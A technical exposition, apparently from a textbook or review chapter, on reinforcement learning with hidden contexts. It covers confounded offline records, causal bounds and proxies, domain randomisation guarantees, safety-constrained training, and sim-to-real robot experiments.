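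A belief can assign probability only to the contexts it allows for. Suppose a controller's belief includes only $a=1.1$ and $a=-1.1$, but the true value is $a=2.2$. The data will move almost all the probability to 1.1, since it has the right sign. The controller then sets $u_t=-1.1\,x_t$, which leaves $x_{t+1}=1.1\,x_t$, so the state grows without limit while the probability of 1.1 keeps rising. Once its belief has settled, this controller can stabilize the system for any $a$ with absolute value between 0.1 and 2.1, while the fixed rule $-0.21\,x_{t-1}$ can do so for any $a$ between −1.21 and 1.21. Which of them is more robust therefore depends on which values of $a$ occur.

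Neural encoders have a less predictable version of the same problem. Kumar and colleagues advise that training should cover whatever the robot will meet. The racing results of Grooten and colleagues show that narrower training can hurt even the Oracle, a policy that receives the correct description of every car and so has nothing to infer. On familiar cars it was the fastest policy on all three tracks, but at Catalunya only 85.3 per cent of the unfamiliar cars finished with it, against 100 per cent with the policy that had no context. The correct description was of little use when the network had never trained on similar values, and sometimes it led to worse results than no description.

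## Learning from records that omit the context

A policy can learn without trials from records of someone else's decisions, such as hospital files or driving logs. The expert who made those decisions often knew more than the records contain. The context may be missing because the robot learning from the records lacks a sensor for it, or because patients' profiles have to stay confidential (Zhang and Zavlanos, 2020, *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information*).

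### Seeing an action and setting it

Suppose a doctor treats 500 mild and 500 severe cases of a disease. The doctor gives a drug to 10 per cent of the mild cases and 90 per cent of the severe ones, with these recoveries:

| | Mild | Severe | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 45 of 50 (90%) | 225 of 450 (50%) | 270 of 500 (54%) |
| No drug | 360 of 450 (80%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |

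The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in mild cases and by 20 in severe ones. If the files omit severity, only the last column remains, and the drug appears to lower recovery by 21 points.

Severity is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the action and its outcome. With $c$ for the hidden context, two different averages are in play:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid a]=\sum_c P(c\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a,c],\qquad \mathbb{E}[r\mid do(a)]=\sum_c P(c)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a,c].$$

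The left expression is the expected reward given that the expert chose $a$. The right expression is the expected reward when the action is set to $a$ regardless of context, which is what a policy that cannot see $c$ does. With the drug, they are $0.1\cdot0.9+0.9\cdot0.5=0.54$ and $0.5\cdot0.9+0.5\cdot0.5=0.70$. Without it, they are 0.75 and $0.5\cdot0.8+0.5\cdot0.3=0.55$. So giving everybody the drug would raise recovery by 15 percentage points compared with giving it to nobody.

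The 54 per cent would be the right forecast for a hospital where 90 per cent of patients are severe cases, and the 75 per cent for one where 10 per cent are. Comparing them amounts to comparing two different hospitals. Transition probabilities suffer in the same way when the context affects the next state. (A hidden cause can also tie an observed feature to the reward, as in the earlier example with the flipped correlation, which is a separate problem.)

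### Why more records do not help

Records from a million patients would only make the estimates of 54 and 75 per cent more precise. The same records could come from a second disease with no hidden severity, where 54 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 75 per cent without it, and a doctor treats half of them at random. For that disease, the drug does harm patients. No method that uses only actions and outcomes can tell the two diseases apart. In causal inference terms, $\mathbb{E}[r\mid do(a)]$ is not identifiable from these data, and Zhang and Zavlanos point out that the same holds for the transition probabilities of a contextual MDP.

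In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) constructed pairs of problems that produce identical data but give the same new policy values that differ by $2\varepsilon H$. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ grows with the context's influence on the expert. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12-1/H^2$, the gap is $H-2/H$, nearly the whole range of possible returns. The context in these problems is drawn afresh at every step and affects the transitions but not the rewards.

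### Bounds and extra samples

The records still limit what the answer can be. Patients who received the drug show how they fared with it. For the others, the outcome with the drug could have been anything between the lowest and the highest reward. With $P(a)$ the share of records in which the expert chose $a$, this gives

$$P(a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a]+(1-P(a))\,r_{\min}\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[r\mid do(a)]\ \le\ P(a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a]+(1-P(a))\,r_{\max}.$$

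In the hospital, the recovery rate is between 27 and 77 per cent with the drug and between 37.5 and 87.5 per cent without it. These intervals overlap. With only two actions, such intervals always overlap or touch, so they are never enough on their own to determine which action is better.

Zhang and Zavlanos therefore used bounds of this kind to speed up learning from new trials. In their test, a robot on a 5-by-5 grid chooses between a red and a green goal. Entering the red cell gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.6 in a context that occurs in a fifth of episodes, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. If the robot does not get the 10, its reward for the step is -1. The demonstrator, who saw the context, mostly entered the red cell when the reward of 10 was likely. The average reward for that step in the records is 3.6, more than the 3.2 for the green cell, but its true value to a robot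 that cannot see the context is 1.2. The formula above gives bounds of 0.012 and 8.592 on this value, which match the bounds they computed. Their learner ran Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network in the guessing game, and replaced any estimated action value that fell outside the bounds with the nearest bound. This does not distort the final result, because the true values lie within the bounds. The learner needed far fewer trials than ordinary Q-learning.

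Tighter bounds need further assumptions. In *Learning without Knowing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) assumed that the expert's choice was on average the best one for the episodes in which the expert made it. No single fixed choice can then beat the expert's own average. They tested this on a simulated racing car whose expert driver knew whether the track was straight or curved. The driving style for straight tracks averaged 0.479 in the records but −0.10 when the car used it on both tracks. The style for curved tracks averaged 0.244 in the records and 0.22 on both tracks. The tightened upper limit, 0.407 for both styles, was correct. In the hospital example, such a limit would be wrong. The doctor withheld a helpful drug from half of the patients, so only 64.5 per cent recover, whereas 70 per cent would recover if everybody received the drug.

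Another assumption limits how strongly the context influenced the expert's actions. Kausik and colleagues measure this influence by $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which knowing the context changes the odds of an action. The doctor gives the drug at odds of 1 to 1 overall and 9 to 1 in severe cases, so $\Gamma=9$. At $\Gamma=1$ the context had no influence, and values close to 1 give narrow bounds. $\Gamma$ cannot be calculated from records that omit the context, so someone who knows how the expert works must supply it.

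If the context stays fixed throughout an episode, it may be possible to infer it from whole trajectories. Kausik and colleagues group recorded trajectories by how their states evolve, and prove that, with enough data, this can recover the correct value of a policy. They assume that the reward does not depend directly on the context and that different contexts change the state in distinguishable ways. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the method clearly outperformed versions that ignored the context.

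### When the mix of contexts also shifts

The expert's patients may also differ from the learner's. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can see the context in its own environment but has expert records that omit it. At first the learner gets no rewards and can only imitate.

The smallest example from Tennenholtz and colleagues has two contexts and two destinations, B and C. Only B gives a reward in context 1, and only C does in context 2. Suppose the expert always chooses correctly and 70 per cent of the recorded trips go to B. A learner that knows context 1 made up 70 per cent of the expert's episodes can work out which destination belongs to which context. Without the proportions, it cannot rule out the reversed rule (C in context 1, B in context 2), which fits the records equally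 well if context 1 made up 30 per cent of episodes. A learner that follows the reversed rule gets no reward in either context. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such a pair of policies always exists when the context does not affect the transitions and there are at least as many contexts as actions.

Imitation is more promising when the context affects only the transitions. A policy that visits states and chooses actions as often as the expert did in the records then earns the same average reward. Tennenholtz and colleagues state that every such deterministic policy is optimal even after a shift, provided that the records cover every context the learner will meet. This seems too strong. If hard contexts are rarer after the shift, a policy could match the expert's frequencies by failing in some of the easy ones. Still, in their test on a grid of four rooms, where only the distribution of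 walls shifted, imitation worked about as well as it did without a shift.

In a simulated recommender system where users' tastes affected the reward, imitating 100 expert trajectories produced an optimal policy when the distribution of tastes did not shift, and worse policies as the shift grew. When the distribution was fully mirrored, the learned policy was catastrophic, even though it had succeeded by its training measure.

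When rewards are available, Tennenholtz and colleagues train the learner on the true reward plus a bonus for resembling the expert, and reweight the recorded trajectories to match the learner's behaviour as closely as possible. They prove that this converges to an optimal policy under any shift within the recorded contexts, but they do not prove that the records make learning faster. In four simulated care tasks, such as feeding and dressing a patient, learners with expert data did better than learners without it, and the reweighting could help considerably when the shift mattered.

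Several sets of records can sometimes fill each other's gaps. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, start with a case without confounding. One hospital shares with the target hospital the effect of treatment given a blood test $w$, and another shares the distribution of test results. For a patient with recorded features $x$, the target's expected reward is then

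$$\sum_w P^{(2)}(w\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}^{(1)}[r\mid x,a,w],$$

with the superscripts marking the hospital that supplies each part. For confounded records they add instruments, which are variables that influence the action but affect the outcome only through it, and proxies, which are measurements related to the hidden context. The data alone do not settle which parts the hospitals share, so this has to come from outside knowledge.

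### Proxies for the missing context

Suppose the hospital files contain two imperfect blood tests, each positive in 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones. The tests respond only to severity, and neither the doctor nor the recovery depends on their results. Among patients who received the drug, the files would show:

| | Second test positive | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 78.4% | 51.1% |
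| First test negative | 61.5% | 62.3% |

Both columns depend linearly on the share of severe cases in each row. All groups of treated patients therefore lie on one straight line relating recovery to positive second tests, and the two rows determine it. Recovery rises by two thirds of a point for every point the positive rate falls. Among all patients, treated or not, 50 per cent test positive, and at that rate the line gives a recovery rate of 70 per cent, which is exactly $\mathbb{E}[r\mid do(\text{drug})]$. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 55 per cent. Neither calculation requires knowing any patient's severity or how accurate the tests are.

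Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, extended this idea from single decisions to whole episodes, with past and current observations in the role of the two tests. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use it to build a model for planning. Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. With $y$ for the observed state,

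$$Q_t(y,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y,c,a)\mid y,a\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(y')\mid y,a\big].$$

The reward term has to be averaged over the contexts that the new policy will meet, while the records contain the mix behind the expert's choices. This is the part that Venkatesh and Malikopoulos identify as confounded. They replace it using the matrices

$$W_k=P_b(Y_k\mid Y_{k-1},a_k)^{-1}\,P_b(Y_k,y_{k-1}\mid Y_{k-2},a_{k-1}),$$

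where $P_b$ denotes frequencies in the expert's records and a capital $Y$ stands for all possible observations at that step. The new policy $\pi$ then receives reward $r_t$ with probability

$$\sum_{\text{histories}}\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid y_k)\Big)\,P_b(r_t,y_t\mid Y_{t-1},a_t)\,W_t\cdots W_0.$$

Every term in this formula is either in the records or part of the new policy. The first step also needs one observation from before the episode.

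The inverse in $W_k$ exists only if the previous observation changes the forecast of the current one in enough different ways. With two possible observations, this means that for every action, the chance of a positive result now must depend on whether the previous result was positive. In the hospital example, the two rows of the table must have different rates of positive second tests, or they do not determine a line. If the rates differ only slightly, small sampling errors change the line's slope a lot. The condition also fails if the context is redrawn independently at every step, because earlier observations then carry no information about the current context.

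The proof also inverts a matrix linking observations to full states, which requires equal numbers of both. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos define the full state as the observed state together with the context, so with two or more contexts there are always more full states than observations. Their simulated intensive-care unit has four observable health states and two risk profiles, which give eight full states but only four observations, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit had already addressed this problem with a model that has a separate proxy for the hidden part of the state alone. That model needs matrices only as large as the number of hidden values (two by two here). *A Spectral Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation for POMDPs* (2021) instead relaxes the condition by using longer stretches of past and future observations.

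Venkatesh and Malikopoulos also leave a gap in the second term of the Bellman equation. They estimate the transitions directly from the records, averaged over the expert's mix of contexts, although the context affects transitions in their model too. The resulting error can be large. In a second grid test by Zhang and Zavlanos, a move succeeded 46 per cent of the time in the records but 18 per cent when the robot chose it without seeing the context. In the intensive-care simulation, the corrected model predicted the course of the illness better than an uncorrected one from the second step on, but its policy earned only about 1.4 per cent more, which is weak evidence that the correction improves decisions.

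### When the problem vanishes

If the files record severity, the learner needs no proxies. It can calculate the recovery rate in each group and weight the groups by their shares among its own patients, which also handles a shift in the mix. This still works only if the expert tried each action in each context. If every severe case had received the drug, the files would contain no evidence of how severe cases fare without it.

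The two averages also agree wherever the context did not influence the expert's choice. In the first grid test, the demonstrator entered the green cell from one side equally often in both contexts, so the recorded average of 3.2 was correct there. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden variables that the expert could see from those that the expert could not. The second kind can still distort the records by influencing the expert's actions, as when a gust of wind jolts a pilot's hand and also pushes the aircraft.

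A learner that gathers its own data can react to a hidden context only through what it has observed so far in the episode. Given that history, observing an action and setting it lead to the same predictions about what follows, so the data must include the history. For example, a robot that brakes gently after feeling a slide will produce records in which gentle braking is associated with oily floors, and keeping only the current state and action brings the confounding back. In a simulator, the learner can gather such data easily and the context is available too, but a simulator fitted to confounded records can inherit their bias.

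## Domain randomisation: the objective and its guarantees

A learner with a simulator can try every action itself, in any context the simulator can represent, so it does not need data recorded by others. But it is unknown which of those contexts the learner will face in reality, so domain randomisation trains a single policy on many of them.

### The training loop

The designer builds a simulator, calibrates it against the real system, and chooses a distribution $\nu$ over its adjustable parameters, such as friction, masses and motor strength. Training then repeats these steps:

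1. Draw a context $c$ from $\nu$ and set the simulator to it.
2. Run the current policy for one episode without showing it $c$.
3. Adjust the policy's weights with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, so as to raise the return.
4. Go back to step 1 and draw a new context.

In practice, many simulators do this in parallel, and the policy is often a recurrent network.

Each episode has a fresh, hidden context, as in a latent MDP with weights $\nu$, so perfect training would produce the best policy for that latent MDP,

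$$\pi_{DR}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\nu}\big[V(\pi,c)\big],$$

where $\Pi$ contains all history-dependent policies. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, take this formula, with a uniform $\nu$, as the definition of ideal domain randomisation. They then bound its sim-to-real gap, which is the value of the best policy for the real environment minus the value of $\pi_{DR}$ there. This is a demanding comparison, because the best policy for the real environment knows the context from the first step.

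### What the guarantee assumes

The real environment has to be one of the simulated ones. A simulator that treats every floor as rigid never simulates a thick carpet, whatever friction it uses.

The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, if it takes the best route. A robot arm meets this condition because it can quickly return to any position, but a parcel robot that breaks when it hits the wall does not, because it cannot return to its earlier states.

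The policy needs memory because it can only infer the context from what happens during the episode. Training must also find the policy with the highest average return, not just a good one.

Theory supports this last premise only in special cases. Fujinami and colleagues proved in 2026 that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, gradient descent finds the best linear rule of a given memory length. Their proof requires the systems' matrices to differ by less than an explicit threshold. It also requires a starting rule that stabilises every sampled system and has an average cost no more than eight times the lowest possible. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) analyses another algorithm, which lowers the average cost at every iteration. In general, this algorithm is only guaranteed to approach points where the gradient is zero, which need not be optimal.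 It provably reaches the optimum if the cost is close to the lowest possible whenever the gradient is small. Neither result covers neural networks.

### From a good policy everywhere to the best average

Suppose there are $M$ environments, and let $g_m(\pi)$ be the loss of policy $\pi$ in environment $m$, meaning the best possible value there minus the value of $\pi$. A loss is never negative. Suppose also that some policy $\hat\pi$ loses at most $C$ in every environment. Then, for each $m$,

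$$\frac{1}{M}\,g_m(\pi_{DR})\ \le\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_j(\pi_{DR})\ \le\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_j(\hat\pi)\ \le\ C.$$

The first inequality holds because the sum on its right adds only nonnegative terms. The second holds because $\pi_{DR}$ has the highest average value and the best possible values don't depend on the policy. Multiplying by $M$ gives $g_m(\pi_{DR})\le MC$ in every environment, including the real one.

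The same argument gives a bound of $C/w_m$ if environment $m$ has weight $w_m$ instead of $1/M$. If training stops at a policy whose average return is $\eta$ below the best, the bound becomes $M(C+\eta)$, so the training error $\eta$ is also multiplied by $M$.

The proof does not require knowing what $\pi_{DR}$ does. It is enough to construct some policy, however impractical, that does well in every environment.

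The policy with the best average can do far worse in one environment than $\hat\pi$ does in any. In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, an agent presses one of two buttons at each of 100 steps. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives less than 0.25 in 404 environments and 1 in the only other one. A policy that tries the right button once and then sticks with the better one falls less than 0.5 short of the best possible total in every environment. Compared with always pressing left, that single try lowers the total reward by more than 0.25 in each of the 404 environments, or more than 101 altogether, and raises it by at most 50 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average therefore never presses the right button. In the remaining environment it falls 50 short of the best possible total, which is more than 100 times the largest shortfall of the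 policy that tries the right button once.

### How the loss grows with the length of the episode

With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $H$ over $H$ steps. If a bound grows more slowly than $H$, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

Chen and colleagues first consider environments that the agent can tell apart, meaning that for any two of them, the next-state probabilities differ by at least $\delta$ in total at some state and action. Their policy $\hat\pi$ picks two candidate environments, goes to the state where they differ most, and tries the informative action there a set number of times. It discards the candidate that fits the results less well and repeats this until one is left, then follows the optimal policy for that environment.

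Because $\hat\pi$ doesn't know which environment it is in, it cannot plan the route to the informative state. It therefore follows each candidate's best route in turn for $2D$ steps. A trip that takes at most $D$ steps on average takes longer than $2D$ at most half the time, so the correct candidate's route succeeds with probability at least one half. Each visit then costs on the order of $MD$ steps. With up to $M-1$ comparisons, the search takes about $DM^2$ steps for each repetition of the informative action. The key step adds another factor of $M$, and with $S$ states the result is

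$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR})=O\!\left(\frac{D M^3\log(MH)\,\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right),$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. The episode length appears only inside logarithms, so the bound grows roughly as the cube of $\log H$. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, recalculated how many repetitions the comparisons need and reduced this to a single factor of $\log(MH)$.

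The bound becomes useless as $\delta$ approaches zero, because the agent then needs a very long time to identify its environment. But it may not have to. For environments that may be arbitrarily similar, Chen and colleagues use a $\hat\pi$ that acts on optimism. Among the candidates it has not yet ruled out, it picks the one that promises the highest long-run reward per step and follows the optimal policy for that candidate until the observed transitions stray too far from the predictions. If a wrong candidate's predictions hold up, the agent earns roughly what that candidate promised, which is at least as much as the real environment's optimum. Confusing the two then does little harm. This policy loses at most on the order of $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, so

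$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR})=O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right).$$

No method can improve on this growth in $H$, apart from the logarithm. With at least 100 environments, ten actions and sufficiently long episodes, any history-dependent policy has a family of environments in which it loses on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$ in some environment. The problem is like finding the one slot machine among $M$ that pays slightly more than the others. Detecting an advantage of size $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries per machine. If $\varepsilon$ is around $\sqrt{M/H}$, the search takes up a fixed share of the episode, and the loss is about $\varepsilon H=\sqrt{MH}$. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of roughly $M\sqrt D$, so how the loss depends on the number of environments remains open.

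These results describe how fast the bounds grow, but the bounds themselves can be very large. For $M=10$ and $D=100$, with the hidden constant set to 1, the bound of order $\sqrt H$ falls below the trivial bound $H$ only after about 215 million steps, or about seven weeks of continuous operation at 50 actions a second.

Without the reachability premise, the loss can be of order $H$. Suppose an agent must choose one of $M$ doors, each leading to a room with no exit. In environment $m$, only the room behind door $m$ gives a reward, which is 1 per step. Nothing reveals $m$ before the choice, so the agent has to guess, and on average it loses about $1-1/M$ of the possible reward. Memory doesn't help because the information comes too late, as it did for the robot that could feel a slide only in the last metre. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to tasks in which a single mistake can't be undone,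 which are often the tasks where a guarantee would be most valuable.

### Infinitely many environments

Friction can take any value in a range, so there are usually infinitely many environments and the bound $MC$ is vacuous. A uniform distribution will almost never draw the exact friction of the real floor, but it can draw values close to it.

Suppose that $\nu$ gives probability $q$ to the environments within distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one. By the argument above, the average loss of $\pi_{DR}$ in this neighbourhood is at most $C/q$. If its value and the best possible value each differ by at most $L\varepsilon$ between the real environment and any neighbour, then

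$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{DR})\ \le\ \frac{C}{q}+2L\varepsilon.$$

Chen and colleagues assume only that the value of $\pi_{DR}$ varies smoothly and obtain a single $L\varepsilon$ term, but the argument also needs the best possible value to vary smoothly. $C$ is again of order $\sqrt H$ up to logarithmic factors, but it now depends on a measure of the family's complexity instead of the number of environments.

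This bound becomes weaker as the randomisation ranges widen. If the range of each parameter is ten times as wide as the neighbourhood, $q$ is one in a thousand for three parameters and one in a million for six. If the ranges are too narrow, the real environment may lie outside them, and then $q$ can be zero.

### Choosing the distribution

Researchers originally chose a broad uniform range for each parameter by hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how much manual tuning this took in earlier work, with repeated trials on the robot, and replaces it with automatic domain randomisation.

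Training begins in a single environment with calibrated parameters. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, which at first coincide. In some episodes, the algorithm sets one randomly chosen parameter to one of its limits and records how well the policy does. For example, if friction currently ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, it may test the policy at 0.4. Once it has enough results at that limit, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it widens the range by moving the limit, say to 0.35. If the average is below a low threshold, it narrows the range, say to 0.45. The policy therefore faces harder variations only after it has mastered easier ones. The paper hypothesises that a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every environment in a very wide range, so it has to learn to adapt during the episode.

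*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) turns the same idea into an optimisation problem, which is to find the most spread-out distribution under which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\nu}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\nu(\text{success})\ge\alpha.$$

The entropy $\mathcal H$ measures the spread of the distribution. A lower $\alpha$ permits more failures in training but also a wider distribution, so the resulting policy may do better over the full range.

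Both methods use simulation results to set how far to randomise. They expand the range wherever the policy performs well enough, whether or not the real environment lies in that direction. Records from the real system can indicate where it lies.

Offline domain randomisation fits $\nu$ to such records before training the policy. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, the parameters $\xi$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the fit maximises the likelihood of the recorded transitions:

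$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\big].$$

They prove that with more and more independent records from a real environment $\xi^*$ within the simulated family, $\mu$ converges in probability to $\xi^*$ and $\Sigma$ to zero, provided that:

- transition probabilities (or densities) are bounded and change continuously with $\xi$;
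- the search for $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ covers a closed and bounded region;
- every candidate distribution gives each recorded transition at least some fixed positive probability;
- only the exact value $\xi^*$, with no spread, reproduces the real transitions for the states and actions in the records.

If the log-likelihood of each transition also changes at a bounded rate as $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ vary, the estimate converges almost surely, meaning that with probability 1 it eventually stays within any chosen distance of the truth.

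The positivity condition is strict enough to rule out Gaussian noise, under which extreme transitions have densities close to zero. Fickinger and colleagues show that convergence in probability still holds under the weaker condition that such transitions are rare. This result does not require independent records either, as long as their statistics are stable over time.

The last condition in the list concerns the recorded agent's actions. If a parcel robot never braked, every friction coefficient fits its records equally well. The fit then approaches the set of distributions consistent with the data, but nothing determines which one it selects. If no simulator matches reality, the fit approaches the distributions that best predict the recorded transitions.

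A successful fit largely removes the factor $1/q$ from the bound for infinite families, because the factor is below 2 once more than half of the probability lies close to the real environment. But the theorems hold only in the limit, and with few records the fitted spread can be misleading. Suppose that each record equals an unknown number $\xi^*$ plus standard normal noise. The fit then sets $\Sigma$ to the amount by which the sample variance exceeds 1, or to zero if it doesn't. With ten records, $\Sigma$ will be zero in about 65 per cent of cases, although the estimate of $\xi^*$ is typically off by about 0.3. The formula averages over $\xi$ separately for each transition, so $\Sigma$ measures how much the parameters seem to vary between transitions, not how uncertain the designer should be about one fixed value.

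In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a distribution that reflects uncertainty about the system. They estimate the matrices of a linear system from $N$ experiments and randomise uniformly over a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate. The ellipsoid shrinks as data accumulate. They prove that the resulting controller's extra cost falls in proportion to $1/N$, which is the best rate any method can achieve with a large amount of data, up to a constant factor. Treating the estimate as exact achieves the same rate, so randomising is hoped to help mainly with small amounts of data. Their experiments support this, but their proof does not, because it requires more data for randomisation than for the simpler method.

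### A safety limit that holds only in simulation

Designers often want a high return while limiting something else, such as collisions. A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward and requires the expected discounted cost to stay within a budget. Domain randomisation can be extended to this case by requiring the average cost over the simulated environments to stay within the budget. However, a policy can meet this requirement and still exceed the budget in some environments. For example, a policy that costs 0 in half of the environments and 2 in the others meets a budget of 1 on average.

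An example by As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, shows that the limit can fail even when every simulator is almost perfect. An agent chooses between actions A and B once. It then lands either in a busy state, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or in a quiet state, which brings neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, landing in the busy state costs $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$ in total. Suppose the budget is 4.95 and the simulators' probabilities are off by 0.05:

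| Action | Chance of busy state, simulated | Expected cost, simulated | Chance of busy state, real | Expected cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 4.95 | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.55 | 4.95 |

Domain randomisation chooses A, which has the higher return and stays just within the budget in simulation. In reality A exceeds the budget, while B would have been safe. A simulator error of $\varepsilon$ puts the real cost $9\varepsilon$ over the corresponding budget, so the violation shrinks with the error but remains for any $\varepsilon > 0$. All the simulators are wrong in the same way, so no choice of $\nu$ helps. The real environment is close to the simulated family but not in it, so the first premise of Chen and colleagues does not hold.

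The proposed repair starts from an upper bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\nu}\big[C_c(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_c(s,a)\big].$$

Here $W_c(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. $L_C$ is an upper limit on how fast the expected future cost can change between states. The last average is over simulated environments and the states and actions the policy visits in them, with later steps discounted. In the example, the added term is 0.45 for both actions, which raises A to 5.40 and B to 4.95, so only B remains permissible.

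As and colleagues turn this into a training method by adding a penalty of $\gamma L_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest $W_c(s,a)$ of any simulator to the cost of every step. They prove that a policy that stays within the budget under the penalised cost also does so in reality. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists, but the example has none, because this penalty is ten times as large as the bound requires and even B would cost 9.

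In practice $L_C$ and $W_c$ are unknown, so SPiDR replaces the penalty with an estimate. At each training step it passes the current state and action to $n$ additional simulators with randomly drawn parameters. It sums the variance of the resulting next states over the components of the state, and adds $\lambda$ times this sum to the cost. Any algorithm for constrained MDPs can then train the policy with the modified cost. The penalty is meant to steer the policy away from situations where the outcome is sensitive to the hidden parameters, since the simulated next states differ most there. In three simulated walking and running tasks, eight or more additional simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

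The guarantee holds for this version only if the estimated penalty is at least as large as the exact one. To prove this, As and colleagues assume that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulated ones, that the simulated next states always vary somewhat, and that $\lambda$ is large enough. But disagreement between simulators cannot reveal an error they all share. In the example, the simulators are identical, and the variance of about 0.25 for each action comes only from chance. The method chooses B every time only if $\lambda$ is about 1.8. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the method still sometimes chooses A and exceeds the real budget, and if it is larger, no policy qualifies. Finding the right value would require knowing how wrong the simulators are. In As and colleagues' tests on a small race car and a four-legged robot, however, SPiDR kept to safety limits that ordinary domain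 randomisation broke.

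## Domain randomisation tested on robots and language-model agents

Robotics laboratories had used domain randomisation for several years before Chen and colleagues bounded its sim-to-real gap in 2021. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviews these experiments and more recent work up to November 2026.

### From random textures to a robot hand

The first experiments randomised only images. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on synthetic pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. Without training on any real pictures, it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. In the same year Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor with a policy trained in randomised simulations. In 2018 Peng and colleagues extended the method to dynamics by randomising mass, friction, damping and time delays.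 Their policy pushed objects with a real robot without fine-tuning.

OpenAI then randomised both images and dynamics to train a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn an object in its fingers. For the harder task in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, it widened the randomisation ranges automatically as the policy improved. OpenAI trained the control policy and the vision system that estimates the cube's state entirely in simulation, and the physical hand solved the cube. It also saw clear signs that policies with memory were learning during a trial without being programmed to, which fits the theory. The solved cube does not isolate the effect of randomisation, because OpenAI credits both randomisation and a custom robot platform it built for the task.

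Automatic widening is still used, for example in *ADEPT* (2026), a training method for dexterous manipulation. In *ADEPT*, an object's mass can end up anywhere from half to three times its nominal value.

### Errors outside the randomised family

Randomising a simulator's parameters cannot correct an equation that is wrong for every value of them. Tan and colleagues ran into this problem in 2018, when randomised dynamics alone did not make their policy work on a real four-legged robot. They first had to improve the simulator's motor model, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. In 2019 Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor equations in their simulator with a neural network. Policies trained in the corrected simulator worked on the real four-legged robot ANYmal without fine-tuning, and could get it back up after a fall.

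Other groups used real data to correct the simulated scene, adjust the randomisation distribution or fine-tune the policy. RialTo (2024) scans a real workspace into a simulator, adds human demonstrations from the real robot, and continues training in simulation with reinforcement learning. According to He and Xu, this raised robustness by more than 67 percentage points over plain imitation across eight manipulation tasks. SimOpt (2019) adjusts the randomisation distribution until simulated runs resemble real ones. Another system, built for grasping, learned to translate randomised images into a standard simulated style. It succeeded in 70 per cent of real grasps without real training data and in 91 per cent after fine-tuning on 5,000 real grasps.

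Soft objects remain difficult for domain randomisation. Matas and colleagues randomised both images and dynamics to train a robot to handle cloth. The real robot succeeded about 90 per cent of the time at the easiest task, but only about 40 per cent at diagonal folding and 47 per cent at hanging the cloth up. He and Xu judge that later work on cloth gained more from changing what the robot learned, for example to a single flinging movement, than from more randomisation. This is only an impression, because the experiments share no benchmark. They also expect randomisation to work less well for touch than for vision, but nobody has run the controlled comparison.

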